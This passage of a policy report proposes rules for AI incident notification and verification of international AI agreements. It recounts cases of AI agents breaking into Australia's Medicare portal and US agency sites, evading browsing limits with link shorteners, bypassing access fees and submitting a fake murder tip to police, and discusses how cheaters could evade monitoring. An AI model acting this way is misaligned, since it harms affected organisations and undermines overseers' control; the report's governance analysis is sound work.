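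A report's content and timing should depend on whether it is routine or urgent. Routine reports cover evaluation results, safeguards and the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. Governments use them to judge whether a model is acceptable, so they should be thorough and can take weeks. An urgent incident notice helps a government stop harm or avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. It should be short and sent before all the facts are known, because a developer that must first finish a complete report will almost always send the notice late.

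| Decision | Routine disclosure | Urgent notice |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Test results, safeguards, residual risk | An event that has done harm or soon could |
| Who reports | The developer | Whoever discovers the event |
| Which governments | The developer's home government, with a summary for partners | The state where the affected system is, and the home government |
| How fast | Before release, then at fixed intervals | Within hours or days |
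| How much detail | Enough for an expert to dispute the conclusions | Time, place, what happened, whether it continues, whom to call |
| Who else may read it | The public, apart from dangerous methods and trade secrets | Few people until the affected party has fixed the weakness |

Developers should not be the only ones with a duty to give urgent notice, because they sometimes know less about an incident than its victims do. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI noticed only after the threat was over and somebody had alerted the FBI, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

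### Current duties and who sees the reports

The European Union, California and New York have each set deadlines for incident reports. The G7 countries and the OECD run a voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima Process reporting framework, in which companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk.

| Instrument | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Position of an affected foreign government |
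|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No right to the report, though the EU may share it under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | No right to the report |
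| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | No right to the report |
| G7/OECD framework | None | Anyone, on an OECD website | Can read the answers, which describe procedures and not individual incidents |

The deadlines are hard to compare because the rules define incidents differently. SB 53 applies to "critical safety incidents", which include a developer losing control of a model that then causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that exposes some government files would probably not qualify. The European code has a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it might not apply to an experimental model that never left the laboratory.

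The same laws also require routine disclosure. Under the European code, developers give the AI Office a report on each covered model, including its evaluations and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Foreign governments can read only what becomes public. The Kenyan or Australian government may therefore know how a company says it handles incidents without knowing that one has occurred on the government's own network.

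### The Medicare breach

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, reconstructs an incident from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which show the events almost hour by hour. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

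| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date, after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check | 1 |
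| 15 September | Its staff confirm the vulnerability | 4 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies have heard, nine days after the email | 4 |

The email was fairly good, but OpenAI sent it late and to the wrong place. In it, the company explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions, said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the slow disclosure. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents.

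The Prime Minister's office received notice 92 days after the breach. About 59% of that time passed before OpenAI had documented the incident, another 32% before it sent the email, and the remaining 10% inside the Australian government. The next table assumes that each deadline had applied to the breach and that OpenAI had met it. Every row except the last counts from 12 August.

| Rule | Latest date for the notice | Days earlier than the actual email |
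|---|---|---|
| 15 days, as in California | 27 August | 14 |
| 5 days, as in the EU code | 17 August | 24 |
| 72 hours, as in New York | 15 August | 26 |
| 24 hours | 13 August | 28 |
| Review of agent records within a week, then 24 hours | 27 June | 75 |

Cutting the deadline from five days to one would have brought the report forward by only four days, while a duty to look for incidents promptly would have brought it forward by another 47. Legislators tend to argue about the length of the reporting deadline, but developers also have an incentive not to look for incidents if the deadline runs from discovery. A good rule would require developers to review the records of agents with internet access within a set time. The reporting deadline would run from when somebody has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, even if the investigation is unfinished.

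*OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks misbehaving agents, links to the site's earlier report that OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than 500,000 dollars a day, which comes to over 180 million dollars a year. The largest developers can afford this, but a small one would need a lighter duty to review records, perhaps limited to agents that can reach the open internet.

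None of the three rules gave Australia a right to be told, so even full compliance might have informed only authorities in the EU, California or New York. A duty to notify the affected state directly would have closed that gap, and a designated contact point could have saved most of the last nine days. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Prime Minister's department, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, finding that procedures that worked for malicious hacking were not designed for this kind of incident, and that officials did not consider the wider implications early because they were unsure how novel the incident was.

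Services Australia has also been slow to report its own failures. An audit covered by iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that, of the 165 data breaches the agency reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, it reported 117 at least 50 days after learning of them. Australian law requires such reports "as soon as practicable", which lets the organisation with the most reason to delay decide how long to wait.

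Australia now wants a firmer rule for AI companies. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a safety regulator and legislation in 2027, and is considering a duty to notify it rapidly. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. A national law also has limited force against a company with little to lose in the country. The review indirectly acknowledges this problem by advising Australia to attract research and training by frontier developers to "maximise leverage" with them, which few smaller states could do.

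### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic searched its records more than once and still found some incidents late. The first search, announced on 30 July, found the three break-ins at companies. In August, staff assembling transcripts for outside evaluators at METR discovered a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. An initial scan of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

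Preparing material for an outsider exposed a gap in the company's own search. This supports giving evaluators access to a sample of the records instead of relying on the developer's word that it has looked, although one instance doesn't prove that outside review always helps. The gap also matters for how governments read reassuring statements. Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that a review had found no unauthorised interactions with the country's government systems. Such a statement is useful because without it a government cannot tell whether nothing happened or nobody checked. It would be more useful if it described which records the company had searched and how.

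Three days later, Anthropic disclosed other incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed tokens and fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

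Philadelphia's police department identified itself as one of the affected organisations. On 18 July, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It reached a site for information about unsolved murders and submitted a fabricated tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

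Anthropic judged that the cases in its October post had minimal real-world impact. To the company, a false form is much less worrying than a break-in, but a detective who follows a false lead, or a victim's family that hears of one, may see it differently. The October post works well as routine disclosure because it sorts the behaviour into types that other developers can look for. But the police also needed a prompt message. They could have discarded the tip within a day if they had been told. The affected party should therefore have a say in rating how serious an incident is, and whether the developer sends a notice should not depend on its own rating.

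### Nuclear accidents and epidemics

Governments have had to write this kind of rule before. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced an accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed in September. It requires a state to notify "forthwith" countries that are or may be physically affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state must report the time, location and nature of the accident and send further information later. All member states must keep contact points available around the clock. The convention therefore gives affected countries a right to be told, which the AI rules in Europe, California and New York do not.

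The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is weak because it covers only releases that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, and the state responsible makes the first judgement. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility and no government ever reported a release. The concentrations over Europe were harmless, so a government could have argued that it had no duty to report. An AI developer required to report a "serious incident" could similarly argue that an incident was not serious.

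AI incidents are also harder to detect. Fallout that crosses a border sets off a neighbour's instruments, but Services Australia did not know that anyone had accessed its portal. An AI notification rule therefore depends more on honest reporting than the nuclear convention does, and needs checks on whether companies and governments are looking for incidents.

The International Health Regulations set more precise rules for reporting. A state has 48 hours to assess reports of an urgent health event and must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment if the event may be an international emergency. Officials ask four questions about the event, which are whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least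 two is yes, the state must notify the WHO. Officials can apply this test before they have complete evidence.

The regulations also let the WHO act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO used this power at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a public notice by the city's health commission, asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. This shows that the power to ask is valuable, but that a 24-hour deadline can fail when it is most needed because the WHO cannot punish a late reply.

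An AI agreement should give governments the right to ask each other about suspected incidents. A government that finds strange traffic in a hospital network could send the network addresses and times to other governments. They would ask their developers whether one of their AI agents was responsible, then reply "no", "yes" or "still checking" within 24 hours. A government could falsely answer "no", but it would find it hard to explain this as an oversight if logs later contradicted the answer.

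### A severity scale with deadlines

Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4 on the IAEA's seven-level scale for nuclear events, then at 5, and raised it to 7 a month after the accident. Neighbours waiting for the final rating would have waited far too long. The first grade of an AI incident should therefore be provisional. The reporting government should choose the higher level when in doubt, and nobody should penalise it for correcting the grade later.

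Four levels would be enough for AI incidents, with 4 as the worst.

| Level | Test | Deadline for first notice | Recipient | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near miss | An agent tried something unauthorised and failed | Quarterly summary | Home government, with anonymised totals for partners | The failed attempt on the Australian health agency |
| 2. Limited | An unauthorised action affected an outsider but exposed nothing sensitive and has ended | 72 hours | The affected organisation and its government | The false murder tip |
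| 3. Serious | An agent entered a government or essential system, or obtained non-public data | 24 hours | The same, plus the home government | The Medicare breach |
| 4. Emergency | Harm is continuing, lives are at risk, or the affected state could mistake the event for an attack | One hour, by telephone | Duty officers of both governments | An agent still active in a foreign power company's network |

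The table grades the Medicare breach by the kind of system the agent entered, because criteria that a duty officer can check within an hour are more useful than estimates of final harm. It was clear at once that the agent had got into a government server, but nobody could know at first what it had taken. Albanese called the effect on personal privacy minor, and a scale based only on damage would have put the breach at level 2.

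Developers should ordinarily send notices at levels 2 to 4 directly to the affected state. Relaying them through the home government adds delay and lets a powerful state decide what its weaker partners learn. Rival governments may not permit direct notice. If Washington, for example, forbade an American company to describe its agents' failures to Beijing, the two governments would have to pass the message through their incident channel, by a separate deadline. The first notice needs only a few facts. A fuller account could follow within a week, and a final one once both sides have finished their investigations.

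### Exposure, blame and overload

Any notice can reveal that the developer's controls failed and alert more people to the recipient's vulnerable server. The second risk is easier to manage. Software researchers commonly tell the maker of a faulty program first and publish the flaw after an agreed period, often 90 days. An AI rule could likewise give the affected organisation the technical details at once, tell other governments only the type of incident, and release the rest after a repair or a fixed period. This would not work for a flaw in encryption used worldwide, which may have no quick repair. Embarrassment for the developer is unavoidable, because other developers need to know what failed to avoid the same failure.

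The fear of blame is a stronger objection, because it can make concealment the sensible choice. Suppose a company would lose $2 million in fines and business if it reported an incident, and $10 million if it hid the incident and someone found out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, hiding the incident has an expected cost of only $1 million. The chance may well be low, since two of the three companies in Anthropic's July disclosure had noticed nothing. The government could lower the cost of reporting to, for instance, $500,000, or raise the penalty for concealment to $30 million, which would bring the expected cost of hiding to $3 million.

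Australia is considering both legal protections for disclosures and criminal penalties. The review suggests modelling the protections on existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how regulators can use what a company tells the government during a cyber incident. It also suggests exploring criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model. This offence could discourage reporting. It would punish the incident itself, so a company that reported one might be giving prosecutors evidence against it. Legislators could avoid this by counting a prompt report in the company's favour and keeping the harshest penalties for concealment. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines can work at all against such rich companies, which is an argument for making executives personally liable for hiding incidents.

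Fear of blame can also discourage states from reporting. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many governments had restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already present elsewhere. Other governments could conclude that reporting early brings penalties. In an AI agreement, members could promise not to impose sanctions or market bans solely because of an incident that a partner reported on time, unless they publish evidence of a continuing danger. A powerful state might still break that promise, but it would have to explain why.

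The last objection, that notices would overwhelm small administrations, holds for raw data. If Anthropic had forwarded every transcript that its first scan flagged, governments would have received 9.2 million files to learn of four incidents. Developers should therefore sort the data, and a government should receive individual notices only about systems in its own country. A few officials could also read the quarterly summaries, since twenty developers using a common form would produce 80 a year. States that cannot staff a telephone at night could share a regional duty desk, as long as it had authority to wake the right person in each capital.

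Even large administrations miss messages. OpenAI's email sat in a Services Australia inbox for 36 hours. But a small state may receive a notice in time and still have nobody who can secure the server. Developers should therefore be required to offer the evidence and technical help that the recipient needs to act. OpenAI voluntarily offered Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, and a country with three cybersecurity officials needs such help more than Australia did.

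## Choosing claims that can be checked and the means of checking them

An incident notice helps only if the sender is honest, and relying on a rival's promise to hold back a dangerous model takes even more trust. Verification can replace some of that trust by checking the promise against evidence, but the promise has to be precise enough for evidence to show that it was broken.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build such checks. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the signatories feared that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress beyond human understanding and control,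 and they thought the tools for a slowdown did not yet exist. The letter did not ask any company to slow down at that time (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that no single lab can risk slowing down alone, which is the reason for involving governments. IFP, an American think tank, has since recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

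### From a goal to a claim

A promise of "no unsafe deployment" is too vague to check. Two governments may disagree about what is unsafe and whether "deployment" includes a company's internal use of a model. An inspector would not know which computers to visit or what would count as a breach.

A checkable claim specifies the computers, the period, the permitted activity and an observation that would prove it false. For example, a government could declare that from 1 March to 31 May the 20,000 chips in one hall of a data centre served only the model that passed an agreed test on 10 February. It could identify the model by a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file of weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, but nobody can recover the weights from the hash, so the government can share it with a rival without revealing the model.

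*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims that technical tools might check. The paper is by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds such tools. In the table, "inference" means running a model that already exists.

| Claim | What a verifier must establish | What could still go wrong if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| These chips do only inference, not training | What kind of work the chips do | An existing model causes harm, or training goes on elsewhere |
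| The model in use is the one that passed evaluation | The tested and deployed weights are identical, and the test result is genuine | The test missed a dangerous skill |
| The training run followed the declared code and data | The declared procedure really produces the resulting model | The procedure itself produces a dangerous model |

A government that wants to slow the development of new models would choose the claim about inference, and one worried about the release of untested models would choose the claim about evaluation. The claim about training suits a rule on what goes into a model, such as a ban on certain biological data.

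Claims that can be checked are useful to weaker states too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, includes benefit-sharing among the promises that states could check. If a leading state promises a partner access to a particular model, the partner could check that the answers it receives come from that model and not a cheaper one.

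All three of Amodo's claims concern known chips, which makes them much easier to check than claims about everything a country does. War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation, and would carry out no such run without declaring it and having it monitored. A declared run can be checked by examining that run, but ruling out undeclared runs requires accounting for every large collection of chips in the country.

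Baker and colleagues divide this larger task into four questions:

- Did the operator really do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the known data centres do any large-scale work that nobody declared?
- Does the state have large collections of chips that nobody declared?

A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If four checks would detect violations 95%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, and the weakest is the search for undeclared chips, a careful cheat will use undeclared chips and face a risk of about 20%. Better tools for examining declared work would not change this figure. Negotiators can avoid the problem by choosing a narrow claim, such as a promise about one hall of one data centre. Checking that promise does not require a search of the whole country, but the promise also offers less reassurance.

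### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, and its authors include both Chinese and Western researchers. The paper discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The names suggest that the first relies on people and institutions, the second on records and calculations that others can repeat, and the third on devices in and around data centres.

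Oversight begins with declarations that others can check. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, companies confidentially report which large computing clusters they own and how they use them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a cross-check on such reports. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the computers would confirm the notice before granting access. A false declaration would then require two companies to cooperate, which is easier to arrange if the same government directs both.

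An audit can reveal more because the auditor can ask questions that nobody wrote down in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. Auditors can discover, for instance, that a safeguard is documented but nobody operates it. They are much less able to see what a computer is doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that even an inspector standing next to a machine can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

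Employees may know of violations that an auditor cannot see. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper lists 1,254. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 94% chance of at least one report. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18%. The real chance could be far lower, because a government can choose loyal staff and frighten the rest. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between staff and verifiers, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. They also warn that automation could reduce the number of potential witnesses. That concern is already relevant, since Willison writes that Claude Code produces 80% of Anthropic's code.

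Verifiers can also interview employees who don't intend to report anything and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. A state with little intelligence capacity would have to rely on a stronger state's findings, and the stronger state might share only those that suit it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access, those that need the suspected state's approval, and those that need special rules on hardware. This grouping is useful to negotiators because methods that need no access are available even before an agreement exists.

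Proof-based methods test a record by repeating the work behind it. If an operator claims that a model gave a certain answer to a certain prompt, a verifier can run the same model on the same prompt and compare the answers. But AI chips do many approximate calculations in parallel, and small numerical differences can change the result, so a dishonest operator could blame a mismatch on this noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that modern inference software produces results that are repeatable to the last bit, as long as the verifier knows the key factors that affect the calculation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that divides training or inference into blocks, which a checker can recompute separately, and accepts small numerical differences. Exact matching makes a mismatch harder to explain away, but a verifier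 that uses a different make of chip from the operator's would probably need to allow for small differences.

Cryptography could eventually make repetition unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, as described in Lawfare, one side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be sure that the right program ran on the right data. The idea appeals to some Chinese researchers as well as American ones. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong complains that American institutions largely write the standards by which American models count as safe. Dong prefers tamper-evident records and cryptographic proof. These tools would let a Chinese official check an American result without trusting the laboratory that reported it, although somebody would still have to choose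 the test.

Infrastructure-based methods build the checking into the data centre. Some recent chips offer confidential computing, where the chip runs a program that both sides have approved, hides each side's data from the other and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run safety evaluations confidentially. A chip's signed statement of what it has done, called an attestation, is persuasive only if the verifier trusts the chip. In a bilateral agreement, an American verifier might have to trust a Huawei chip, and a Chinese verifier an Nvidia one. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's security features of this type. If flawed security meant replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each, the new chips would cost $120 billion.

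Separate devices avoid some of this difficulty because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to existing chips. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic for later checking without requiring a processor that both sides trust. Other sensors could measure electrical power for comparison with what the declared work should need. These measurements are imprecise, and an error of 5% in a cluster of 100,000 chips leaves 5,000 chips unaccounted for, which Baker and colleagues would count as large-scale computing.

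A verifier can also limit what chips can do instead of monitoring them. Chips must exchange enormous amounts of data to train a large model, but little to answer users' questions in text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests giving groups of chips fast internal connections but slow external ones. A group of 128 chips could then serve a model efficiently but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables, but not the operator's code.

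Baker and colleagues' six layers fit these headings reasonably well. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence are forms of oversight, while chip security features, network taps and power or other analogue sensors are infrastructure. Recomputation fits less neatly. They pair it with analogue sensors, because a sensor can show how hard the chips worked but not whether the operator described the work truthfully. They also require each layer to answer all four of their questions by itself, so that if one layer fails, another can still catch the violation. A list of oversight, proof and infrastructure methods does not guarantee this, because an agreement could include all three without anyone looking for undeclared chips.

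Technical methods matter more between states than within one. A government that suspects a domestic company can demand documents or send the police, but it cannot do this abroad. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates methods of governing inference in different settings, and its ratings reflect this difference. It gives three methods only a supporting role in domestic regulation but rates them among the main ones in agreements between several jurisdictions: attestation of inference, cryptographic signing of an AI system's use of tools, and attestation of evaluation results.

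### One claim from declaration to verdict

Suppose an American company says one of its data centres serves only a model that passed an agreed evaluation, and China wants to check that claim. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checks between rival states, describes how most of the checking could work.

The company first declares which servers the claim covers and gives the hash of the model's weights. To confirm that the evaluation used the same weights, both sides could run the test in a secure environment that calculates the hash itself and releases only the hash and the score. If this hash differs from the declared one, the company tested a different model and the claim fails before anyone visits the data centre.

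Inspectors next confirm that network taps cover the declared servers. While the servers run, the taps hash their traffic and send only the hashes to the Chinese verifier. The company keeps the full records. The hashes reveal nothing about users' prompts or the model, but if the company later altered a record, it would no longer match its hash.

After the work is finished, the verifier chooses which parts to examine. It might pick 500 of 50,000 segments at random. The company loads the records of those segments into a secure computing facility with no outside connection. Machines there run the declared model on the recorded prompts and compare its answers with the recorded ones. The facility releases only what the two sides agreed on in advance, such as "499 matches and one mismatch". The two sides negotiate separately over who runs the facility and protects its secrets.

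A mismatch can result from an error as well as from cheating. The working draft mentions cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in memory, and bugs in the evaluation software. The verifier should repeat the calculation on other machines, examine neighbouring segments and ask the company for an explanation. If the mismatch disappears on other machines, it was probably an error. If 40 segments fail every time and their answers match those of a different model, the company has broken its promise. Missing records need a separate rule, because otherwise a company could benefit from losing incriminating ones.

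The verdict should be "consistent with the claim", "unresolved" or "contradicted". A "consistent" verdict shows that these servers probably ran the tested model during the period in question. It is not evidence about other servers, and it does not show that the model is safe.

### What random rechecking can catch

A verifier can have a good chance of discovering a large violation by repeating only part of a data centre's work. Let *q* be the probability that it rechecks any given segment of the work, and let *k* be the number of false segments, meaning those whose record does not match the work done. The verifier misses any given false segment with probability 1 − *q*, and all of them with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

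| Share of segments rechecked | 30 false segments | 300 false segments | 3,000 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The chance of detecting a violation depends on the sampling rate and the number of false segments, not on the size of the data centre. A verifier that rechecks 1% of segments is as likely to catch at least one of 300 false segments among 10,000 as among a million, but it has to recheck 100 segments in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Negotiators should therefore begin by asking how many false segments a violation that matters would need. If the answer is 3,000, rechecking one segment in a thousand gives a 95% chance of detection. If 30 would do serious harm, the verifier has to recheck about one in ten.

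These percentages assume that the verifier picks segments at random and independently, and that the operator commits to its records beforehand without being able to predict the choice. They also assume that rechecking always detects a false segment. If it detected only half of them, the chance of catching at least one of 300 false segments at a sampling rate of 1% would fall from 95% to 78%. The most demanding assumption is that the records cover all the work. Work at an undeclared site cannot be selected, so its *q* is zero however many segments the verifier rechecks elsewhere.

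The calculation must also include false alarms. If the verifier rechecks 10,000 segments a day and honest errors affect one in a thousand, it will have ten mismatches to investigate every day. An error rate of one in 100,000 would produce one every ten days. The working draft warns that if errors are frequent, treating each as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, while dismissing them all would let a cheat pass off real violations as malfunctions. Tests before an agreement begins should therefore measure how often honest systems fail.

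Checks can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. The working draft borrows a rule from computer security: cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. A 26% chance of detection is enough if that loss is about four times the gain. It would not deter a government that expects one secret project to settle the competition for good. Delay also matters, because a verdict six months after the violation does little to lower the trust threshold.

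### What the reports assume and how ready they think the methods are

The three longest reports on AI verification start from different assumptions, which explains some of their apparent disagreement. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. Scher and Thiergart wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with extinction risk from AI. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes difficult conditions so that its conclusions will still apply if technology and politics develop badly.

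| Report | Main assumptions | Readiness | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | A state is determined to hide violations, and the rules cover thousands of advanced chips used for months | Methods that rely on personnel need little preparation; cheats will probably be able to get around chip features, taps and sensors until research advances | Small-scale computing, the wording of good rules, the choice of verifier |
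| Harack and colleagues | Developers can spread training across many sites, algorithms improve fast, security agencies use AI, and treaties may cover even their secret uses | States cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort | Weapons and other mobile devices; detection of AI emergencies remains uncertain |
| Scher and Thiergart | Leaders strongly support an agreement, states take part in AI projects, and well-resourced states may cheat | Physical inspections could start at once, but most methods need years of research | Tracking every copy of a model, weak evaluations, dispersed training |

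Scher and Thiergart think that the vast majority of the verification methods they describe are not ready. They still think states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. If a government cannot trust the location a chip reports, it can send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras. The shortage of technology is therefore partly a political problem, because a state that refuses inspections has to wait longer for an agreement that others can trust.

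Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to introduce, while Harack and colleagues say that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing. Both can be right. A whistleblower programme may expose a violation, but nobody can reliably estimate the chance that it will. Such a programme may be enough to check a modest promise about testing, but it is not enough for a government deciding whether to stop its own frontier research.

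Harack and colleagues' optimism about the next five years depends on building new infrastructure as well as on research. One scheme they describe requires simple verification hardware inside data centres, plus a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that can analyse confidential data. They already consider some other agreements verifiable, such as those to pool resources for a common project, because the shared institution gives its members enough information about how it uses the resources. Sharing chips or knowledge is also verifiable to a degree, but the sender has to accept a risk that the recipient will misuse them. A weaker state that wants chips from a stronger one may therefore have to offer evidence of how it uses them.

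Agreement among the reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share some authors. Miles Brundage worked on both the RAND and the Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher on both the MIRI and the Oxford reports. Guillem Bas, who co-wrote the 2025 article proposing a second-order policy for AI, also co-wrote the Oxford report. There was less agreement when the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted a wider group of experts, including several of these authors, about verification built into hardware. Their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars for production at scale to "total impossibility".

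More recent work has narrowed some technical questions but not the political ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce limits on AI chips and assesses their technical feasibility, but not the legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms still vary in maturity and that finding practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

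### What the pilots have tried

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses a technique called DiFR to compare a model's outputs with a repeat of the calculation, allowing for small numerical differences. The firm is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a computer's memory between tasks. The pilot corresponds to the middle of the process described above, in which a verifier captures evidence and then repeats a sample of the work.

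Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted racks of H100 servers in a research cluster with verification equipment. A government-funded red team, a group of experts who play the part of an attacker, then tries to defeat the equipment. The team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is better than having a developer test its own product, because a verification tool is valuable only if it withstands people who want it to fail.

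Amodo's article describes both projects but gives no figures for detection rates, false alarms or costs. It was also written by developers who want support for their field. The projects are therefore evidence that engineers can assemble the equipment, but not yet that it works against a state. A single rack also avoids many difficulties of a full data centre, where thousands of machines fail, are moved and receive software updates.

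According to the working draft, verification equipment will probably have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For Baker and colleagues' example of $120 billion worth of chips, that would be less than $12 billion, and ideally less than $1.2 billion. The draft also sets a target of installing the equipment within weeks or months, using parts that suppliers already make. A pilot that reported its costs and false alarms would show how far current equipment is from these targets.

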